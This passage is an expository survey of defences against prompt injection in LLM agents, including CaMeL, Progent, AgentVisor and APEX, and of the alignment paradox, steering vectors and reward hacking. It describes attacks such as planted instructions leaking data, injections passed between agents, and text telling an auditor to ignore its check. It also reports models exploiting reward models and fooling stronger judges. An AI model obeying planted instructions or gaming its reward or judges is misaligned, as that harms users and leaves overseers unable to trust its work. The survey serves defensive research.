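The software that enforces such limits is called a *reference monitor*. Narisetty and colleagues list three requirements for one, dating from the 1970s: it must check every action, resist tampering by attackers, and be small enough for people to verify. A language model is clearly too large to meet the last requirement, and most designers of these defences leave the final check to ordinary code.

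But withholding a tool only works when the task doesn't require it. An assistant asked to answer a claimant needs to send email, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that planted text can then make it send confidential data in a plausible message. To prevent this, the monitor has to check what the message contains and where the address came from.

David C relays a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After opening a stranger's email, the assistant could do only what the stranger may do. This would block the false refund, but it would also block every legitimate one, because anything a model writes may depend on anything it has read. A less restrictive rule has to track individual pieces of data.

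### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* gives each piece of data a label that records where it came from and who may see it. When a program combines two values *a* and *b* into a new value *c*, the label follows. If *S* is the set of sources and *R* the set of permitted readers, then

*S*(*c*) = *S*(*a*) ∪ *S*(*b*)

*R*(*c*) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*)

so *c* has every source that either value had, and only people who may see both values may see it.

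Suppose the user and the claimant are allowed to read the claim, and the user and the finance team are allowed to read the payroll file. Only the user is then allowed to read a summary that draws on both, so the monitor would block any email sending it to the claimant. A second rule could block any payment to an account number that came at least partly from the claimant. The monitor can apply both rules without recognising an attack.

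This approach requires the initial labels to be correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems generally treat whatever the user types as trusted, although someone could trick the user into pasting in a stranger's text.

### CaMeL and the two models

Labels don't help much if a single model reads everything, since all its output would then carry the label of the least trusted email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models and an ordinary program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example in which an assistant finds Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tells him about a meeting:

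1. The *planner*, a model that receives the user's request but never the messages, writes a short program. It reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. The *interpreter*, an ordinary program, runs the plan. It fetches the messages and labels them with their source and permitted readers.
3. The *reader*, a second model with no tools, receives the messages and returns an email address. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the messages and doesn't show it to the planner.
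4. Before anything goes out, the interpreter passes the call, its details and their labels to a policy, a piece of code that allows or denies the call.

Suppose one of the messages contains an order to forward the user's mail to a thief. The order may fool the reader, but the reader can only return an address, which at worst is the thief's. It can't add a forwarding step, because the interpreter runs only what the planner wrote. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such agents, finds in a similar example that planted text also can't change the email's subject or body, and that the recipient's address keeps its untrusted label.

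An attacker gains very little by learning that there is a meeting at three. If the plan had attached a confidential document, the policy would have had to intervene. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the policy can block such an email if the recipient isn't authorised to see the document, even when the reader took the address from a poisoned source.

Separating the two models isn't enough without the labels. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which the plan sends a reply that the reader has drafted. Planted text can't add a tool call, but it gets the reader to quote the user's private notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. With labels, the interpreter marks the draft as private because one of its inputs was private, and a policy can block the plan from sending it.

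AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, has 97 user tasks in banking, team chat, travel and office work, and 629 attack cases. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

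### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee that every tool call follows a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add new ones. The interpreter also enforces the policy on every call. An attacker who completely controls the reader can therefore still cause anything that both the plan and the policy allow.

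In the refund example, if the user asks her assistant to pay whatever the department head has approved, the plan needs a branch that pays when the reader finds an approval. The false message sends the interpreter down that branch without breaking the guarantee. A policy could require the approval to come from the company's travel system, but it would then also reject honest claims whose approval appears only in an email. This is the dilemma in the impossibility argument.

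The choice of branch can also leak a secret. If a plan sends one message when a private file mentions redundancies and a different one when it doesn't, the recipient learns whether the file mentions them, even though neither message quotes it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side-channel leaks, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that the attacker triggers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing the plans' Python-like language with a stricter one, partly because Python's error handling makes it hard to guarantee where information goes.

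The guarantee also fails when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants' details. The first agent fetched the details from a database that also contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent had them summarised and put the summary, which included the instruction, into its request to the third agent. Each agent kept its own guarantee, but the third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that also emailed the details to an outsider.

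The fix is to pass untrusted values separately from the request, so that no planner reads them. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. Judging by the 0.2% rate, ordinary attacks seldom exploit the gap, but an adaptive attacker would target it. The system completes fewer tasks with the fix, though the loss is smaller with stronger models.

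CaMeL also applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so it is awkward to write a rule about a whole task, such as that an open incident ticket must eventually be closed. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the entire plan before any tool runs. Their check could, for example, reject a plan that pays a refund before looking up the trip, and describe the faulty path so the planner can repair it. The check is conservative about loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

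### Permissions that change during the task

A planner that never sees the user's mail can handle "if this is a meeting request, add it to my calendar", because it can foresee both outcomes, but it can't handle "do what Alice's to-do list asks", because the next step is in Alice's email. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks like this, in which untrusted content has to determine what the system does, to be the deepest open problem for these defences. The current answer is to ask the user for approval, which they may give out of habit.

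*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible system built around nearly the same example. The agent reads and plans as usual, but a monitor checks each tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone. For Alice's list, the rules allow only a search for an email with the right sender and subject, and the monitor blocks everything else.

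The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted on Slack. The rule-writing model now proposes a new policy *P*′ that allows these steps, and a logic solver compares it with the old policy *P*. If *A* is the set of tool calls that a policy allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, which the user gives in this case. Suppose a later email contains an order to forward the inbox to an outsider. The order may fool the rule-writing model, but permission to send email would be another expansion, which the user can refuse. Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement* because the set of permitted calls can't grow unless someone approves.

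With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before on both. However, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Confinement therefore contributed nothing to these results, which mostly measure how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules.

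The effect of approval is clearer in other settings. When Progent kept its first policy throughout, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a real user might get few enough approval requests to keep reading them.

A model that writes a policy from a vague request has to guess what the user meant to allow. "Sort out the refunds", for example, may or may not include paying them. Shi and colleagues accept that an ambiguous task can lead to excessive permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people also make errors when they write rules by hand, and that letting a model update the rules may create new weaknesses. It recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate each update.

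This objection has reasonable answers. The model writes the first policy before it reads any text from strangers, so an attacker may benefit from a loose permission but can't ask for one. The assistant can also ask the user at the start whether to pay the claims or only list them. Progent also lets a company set permanent rules that no task policy can override, so a ban on payments to accounts that aren't already on file would hold even if the user's request is vague.

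### A second model or a fixed contract

Instead of writing rules, a developer can have another language model judge each tool call. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an auditor that receives the standing instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a brief record of earlier steps, but not the raw emails or web pages. The auditor checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified.

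If the auditor rejects a call, it gives a reason, and the agent proposes a corrected call. Under indirect attack, agents finished 66.67% of users' tasks when they could make this correction, compared with 13.33% when the auditor simply blocked bad calls. But the corrected call runs without another audit, so the auditor can't catch it if it is also bad.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentVisor reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 45.14% to 0.69%. The agent completed 85% of ordinary tasks with or without AgentVisor, but took about 1.4 times as long with it. The auditor can assess requests that nobody has written rules for, but its verdict is a prediction, with no guarantee like CaMeL's. An attacker may also be able to influence the auditor, since her text can affect the proposed call and the summaries of earlier results. In a mild test of this, Ying and colleagues planted text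 that told the auditor to ignore the security check, and none of those attacks succeeded.

*APEX* (2026), published in October, goes back to fixing permissions in advance. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that specifies the authorised actions and how the agent may obtain each detail. For a refund, the contract might require the amount to come from the claim and the account number from the staff records. Before a payment goes through, APEX tries to reconstruct each detail from its permitted source, and it rejects the payment if the values don't match. When several values would fit, a model chooses among them, so the check still depends partly on the model's judgement.

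APEX also replaces selected details in untrusted text with decoys, which are random codes that no authorised step would copy. If one of these codes appears as the recipient of an email, the agent must have used a source that the user didn't authorise, and APEX stops the email.

The APEX researchers ran the earlier defences themselves, all with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Defence | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | ASB: ordinary tasks completed | ASB: attacks that succeeded |
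|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 17.0% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 76.3% | 1.1% | 88.2% | 13.8% |
| Progent | 87.6% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 14.3% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's 13.8% on ASB seems surprising for a system with a security guarantee. A likely reason is that ASB puts the attacker's tools next to the legitimate ones, and CaMeL trusts the tool descriptions its planner reads. Progent did much worse on ASB here than in its developers' tests, which used a different model. The top-ranked system's developers produced the ranking, so it needs independent replication.

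Most of APEX's protection on ASB came from the contract check. Without it, 57.6% of attacks succeeded, nearly as many as with no defence. Removing the decoys made no difference on ASB, but it raised attack success from zero to 6.45% on a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions.

APEX doesn't protect against harm done through an authorised action using authorised information. Its developers give the example of a user who asks for a reply based on an email thread when the attacker controls what the reply will contain. The false refund can be another example if the contract accepts an email as evidence of approval, because every detail of the payment then has a permitted source. Progent has the same limit, and Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. These systems also don't protect a user who reads a misleading summary and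 makes the payment herself.

The best defense is to use evidence that the claimant can't create or change. If a contract takes the approval from the travel system and the account number from the staff records, she can falsify only the amount, and a cap on each payment limits how much she can gain by doing so.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues set out to extend Nasr and colleagues' work on defences inside the model to defences outside it, but they tested only Progent.

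The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and as the writer of Progent's rules. Each of the three runs combined every attack goal with eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings. The standard attack presents its orders as important instructions. The adaptive attack describes the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. Progent accepted expansions in this test too.

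| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording, meant to deceive the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey. The zero success rates for office work can't be credited to Progent, because the agent ignored planted orders there even without a defence. In the other settings, Progent's use reduced average attack success from about 39% to 6% for the standard attack and 4% for the adaptive one.

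Progent withstood the attack, but the test used only one hand-written template. Nobody used an algorithm to optimise the attack, and nobody tried to reach a harmful goal using only actions the policy already allowed, which is where the design is weakest. The researchers, whose company builds tools for agent security, describe the results as preliminary. The *APEX* tests include a stronger attacker that revises its text automatically. On a subset of ASB, this attacker raised attack success against CaMeL from 10.75% to 26.25%, while success against APEX stayed at zero. These two tests don't establish that a check outside the model is harder to beat than a detector, though it may well be.

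### How much function to give up

In the June test, Progent reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Part of the drop probably came from a weak model writing poor rules, since GPT-4o lost little. The drop also depends on the defence's design. CaMeL lost seven points on AgentDojo, while the strict tracking that stopped every forged record in tests by Choi and colleagues lost fifty.

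An average like this doesn't show how much the loss varies by task. Strict rules have almost no effect on tasks that the user can specify fully in advance, but they may rule out tasks that take their direction from a stranger's text. A company can therefore apply them only where a mistake would do serious damage. For refunds, a model with no payment tool could read each email and fill in a form with the claimant's name, trip number and amount. An ordinary program would compare the form with the travel records, pay the claims that match and send the rest to a person. The false claim would go to that person because no approved trip matches it, but so would some honest claims.

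A strict monitor also produces a useful record of blocked actions. David C expects attackers to need several tries before an attack works, and he advises companies to log tool calls and investigate those that fail. If a claimant's first forty messages each trigger a blocked payment, for example, the company could notice her after any of them.

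## Does alignment make a system easier to subvert?

West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that the better developers align a model with human values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to turn the model against those values. If so, better training for a company's email assistant might help a dishonest claimant. The research nonprofit FAR.AI makes a separate argument about attacks that arise during training. Many alignment methods use one AI system to judge another, and the system being trained can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes.

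### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin start from the premise that a model can't know what good conduct is without knowing what bad conduct is. Alignment training sharpens this distinction and separates it from everything else the model has learned, such as grammar or accounting. An adversary might then reverse the distinction without changing the rest, leaving a model that is just as competent but has the opposite values.

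Some evidence supports the first step. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from a model's training data made the model less likely to write such text but also worse at recognising it. However, knowledge of bad conduct can also help the defender. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained on toxic text produced more of it at first, but later training removed this behaviour more easily.

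The paradox takes three forms, in which the adversary changes the model's internal state, its input or its output.

### Changing the internal state

While a language model processes a prompt, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can average the states that go with one kind of behaviour and subtract the average for the opposite kind. The difference, μ, is a *steering vector*. Adding it to the state *v* pushes the model towards the first behaviour, with a strength λ:

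*v*′ = *v* + λμ

Subtracting the steering vector pushes the model the other way, so defenders can use steering too. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that steering suppressed much, but not all, of the harmful behaviour that earlier training had caused.

The refund claimant can't steer the assistant because she can only send it email. Customers of a closed model normally can't steer it either. Anyone who downloads an open model can, but a person who steers her own copy is misusing the model rather than attacking its principal.

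The paradox also requires steering to work better when the distinction is clearer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested this on six models with 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. It measured how far apart the average states for the two kinds of answer were, relative to the spread within each kind. This separation had a correlation of 0.76 with how much the model's preference shifted per unit of steering strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found a similar link in Llama 2 7B Chat.

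Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found practically no link (−0.045) across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't adjust the distance for spread, and they scored freely written answers instead of multiple-choice answers, which may explain the disagreement. Bad behaviours such as sycophancy were among the easiest to induce. But steering fell well short of reversing the model's values while leaving everything else intact, because it also damaged the answers. Their average relevance fell to 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 when the researchers prompted models to show the same traits.

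None of these experiments tests whether alignment itself makes a model easier to steer, because they compare different behaviours rather than the same model before and after more alignment training. Bhattarai and Alhanai also say their results show correlation, not causation.

Alignment could plausibly make a system easier to subvert by giving the adversary a more accurate steering vector, but it could also make subversion harder by moving the model's normal state further from the bad one. Suppose a weakly aligned assistant pays a doubtful claim once its state has moved a distance of 2 towards "pay". The adversary's vector is inaccurate, so only half of each push goes in the right direction, and she needs a push of 4. With a better-aligned assistant, her vector is perfect. If the distance has grown to 3, she needs a push of only 3, as the paradox predicts, but if it has grown to 6, she needs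 a push of 6, and alignment has made her task harder. To find out whether alignment makes subversion easier, researchers would have to measure the smallest effective push at several stages of one model's training.

### Changing the input

The second form needs no special access, so it is the one a dishonest claimant could use. For evidence, West and Aydin rely on Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, who treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, with weight α, and a well-behaved one:

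*P* = α*P*<sub>−</sub> + (1 − α)*P*<sub>+</sub>

A prompt changes the weights. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e<sup>β</sup>, where β measures how sharply the two sources differ. If α is small, the odds become even after about

*n* = ln(1/α) / β

sentences. However small α is, a long enough prompt will therefore turn the model, unless α is exactly zero. Reducing α helps surprisingly little. With β at 5, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences.

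Alignment training could even shorten the prompt if it raised β enough. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times as large in a Llama 2 model trained on human feedback as in a model that had only been pretrained. To keep the prompt the same length after a fivefold rise in β, α would have to fall to its fifth power, for example from 1% to one in ten billion.

West and Aydin overstate this work when they cite it as theoretical and empirical evidence of their dilemma. Wolf and colleagues leave open their conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour easier to reach. They also say that pretrained models need little provocation to behave badly, so the aligned model was probably still harder to subvert. They could not extract a real "bad source" from the model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly. About three sentences from this copy were enough to make the aligned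 model behave badly. A standing instruction to behave well delayed that by about one sentence.

Those experiments used models from 2023. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra resisted planted instructions much better than the models they replaced, although Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor on one browser test. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of alignment, because developers also trained the newer models against such attacks and made them more capable. Still, such large improvements would be surprising if better alignment generally made models much easier to subvert.

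### Changing the output

In the third form, the adversary lets the model answer as usual and has a second model rewrite the answer to suit her. West and Aydin suggest that an aligned model would help to train this second model. It may refuse to turn a truthful text into propaganda, but it will correct propaganda, and it will do this better the better aligned it is. The adversary can then train the second model to turn the corrected texts back into the propaganda.

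This attack requires control of the channel between the model and its reader, which the claimant doesn't have. An adversary could have it by running a website that passes questions on to another company's model. The attack also leaves the model's conduct unchanged, since the model answers honestly and the adversary deceives the reader. If the developer signed each answer, a reader who checked the signature could detect the change, however well aligned the model was. West and Aydin ran no experiments, so their article doesn't show how much an aligned model's corrections would improve the rewriter.

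### The judge as a target

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) divides the systems used in alignment methods into a main system, which will do the work, and *helpers*, such as reward models, which train or check it. Even if every rater is honest and nobody has tampered with the data, a reward model will still make some mistakes, and training rewards the main system for finding them.

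How likely this is depends on whether the main system is able to exploit the helper and whether training gives it an incentive to. FAR.AI rated several methods on both, and describes the ratings as subjective:

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems helping people to judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
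| Imitating examples of human behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Using AI tools to audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation does well because the system only has to match its examples and gains nothing from a high score elsewhere. The system's ability also tends to level off at about human level. An audit tool gives no training signal, but a developer who has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to discard it after one failed audit. If she keeps adjusting the training until the model passes, she may select a model that fools the audit.

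### Why an optimiser finds rare errors

Suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to one bad answer in every 100,000. A developer who checks 1,000 random answers has a 99% chance of seeing none of these errors. But a process that generates a million answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost certainly keep an error, since about ten of the million will be errors. Training is more efficient because it can reach the error in small steps. If an answer with one apology scores slightly higher than usual, training makes apologies more common, and the model soon produces answers with two.

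Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, analysed the same problem in learned simulators, where an AI system practises before it acts in the real world. A simulator may be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that the system learns to visit again and again. They therefore propose judging a simulator by its worst case. If *V*<sub>π</sub>(*M*) is how well a policy π does in the real world *M*, and *V*<sub>π</sub>(*M*′) how well it seems to do in the simulator *M*′, the developer should look for

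min<sub>*M*′</sub> max<sub>π</sub> | *V*<sub>π</sub>(*M*) − *V*<sub>π</sub>(*M*′) |

This resembles adversarial training for image classifiers, except that the system's own policy takes the place of the attacker. Dann and colleagues also prove that finding the most revealing policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the simulator's error is the reward. The kind of algorithm used to train a system is therefore well suited to finding flaws in the training setup. In experiments on control tasks, their method reduced prediction errors in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They expect the approach to work for reward models too.

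No one in this story intends any harm, but FAR.AI calls the relationship adversarial because the main system's score rises when the helper errs.

### What happens to real reward models

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that too much training against an imperfect reward model can make answers worse by a more reliable standard. Recent work suggests that the problem persists with newer reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

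A more capable judge doesn't necessarily solve this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, given enough training, learned patterns that fooled much stronger language models acting as judges, including GPT-4.1. Similarly, FAR.AI says that an adversary that began with no knowledge of Go was beating KataGo decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time.

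Fixed rules are exploitable too. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about charts but was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, while its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. These figures cover one pair of models, and the survey draws no general conclusion about larger models from such comparisons.

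Developers usually limit the damage by reducing the reward as the model moves further from its original behaviour. This keeps its answers closer to the kinds that raters have judged, but it also restricts how much the model can improve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers need both these limits and a better reward, because the limits can't repair an unreliable reward and even a better one would fail under unlimited optimisation. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes training one model to find a reward model's flaws and another to detect when an answer exploits them. The detector then lowers the reward for suspicious answers during the main training. With enough training, though, the main system might learn to get past the detector, because it is a trained model too.

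### Does safety have to hold on every input?

Critics of FAR.AI's argument think it requires too much of reward models. A reward model has to be right only about the answers the current model gives, so it doesn't matter if some bizarre text the model never writes would score highly. If people keep rating fresh answers during training, an exploit will show up among them, and the raters can correct it. On this view, a fragile reward model means the developer has to collect more ratings, but it doesn't make the final system unsafe.

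FAR.AI accepts that such corrections help, but it worries that training may find exploits faster than people can correct them, and that people can't correct an exploit that also fools them. In one known case, a system learned to look as if it had grasped an object when it hadn't. The number of fresh ratings a developer would need has to be found by experiment, and it may differ between today's assistants and systems whose work people can barely judge.

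A related dispute is about systems that plan. Suppose an assistant has learned to value settled refund claims, but the score it uses to compare plans wrongly counts a claim as settled if the claimant's messages have disappeared. The critics would say that this flaw hardly matters, because the assistant learned to settle claims by looking up trips and asking for receipts, so those are the plans it will consider. In their view, it has no more reason to search for flaws in its score than a person who wants to be healthy has to search for ways to fool her doctor.

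The reply is that a planner's search determines which inputs the score has to handle. An assistant that generates many plans and carries out the highest-scoring one can find a flaw in the score without aiming to. Deleting the messages is quicker than checking the trips, so that plan may score highest. The more plans the assistant compares, the more likely it is to find a rare flaw, so testing the plans that a weak planner considers reveals little about a strong one.

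The critics answer that a sensible agent wouldn't plan like this. It would use planning to find a receipt or arrange a meeting, and would reject plans that look strange. That may be true of some designs, but then the agent's judgment of what looks strange has to be reliable for the plans its search finds. How much robustness a system needs therefore depends on how it chooses its actions. For a model that imitates people, the main risk is inputs from outsiders, whereas a model that ranks a huge number of plans by a learned score can pick a bad plan that the score wrongly rates highly, even with no outsider involved. Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning are somewhere in between, since much of the search takes place during training and the agent keeps the habits that the search found.

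### When a flaw becomes dangerous

FAR.AI worries more about vulnerable helper systems than about an aligned main system that outsiders can sometimes trick. It would consider robustness solved even if attackers could always trick AI systems into giving them 10% more in a trade. It would also accept attackers briefly diverting most of a system's resources, as long as they did no permanent harm and eventually ran out of tricks.

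By this standard, an assistant that serves a company faithfully but occasionally pays a false claim is merely flawed if its payments can't exceed $5,000 a month. The company can estimate the loss and decide whether the assistant is worth it. The same assistant is dangerous if it can empty the company's accounts, or if a single message works on the copies used by a million companies before anyone can respond.

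A flaw in a helper can do harm without any adversary, because training may pass it on to the main system. If a reward model overvalues apologies, the assistant apologises too much, which is annoying but easy to notice. If it overvalues prompt payment, the assistant may pay claims that are false because of an honest mistake. The monthly limit also caps this loss, as long as ordinary software enforces it. If another learned model decides when to make exceptions, the assistant may have learned how to get them.
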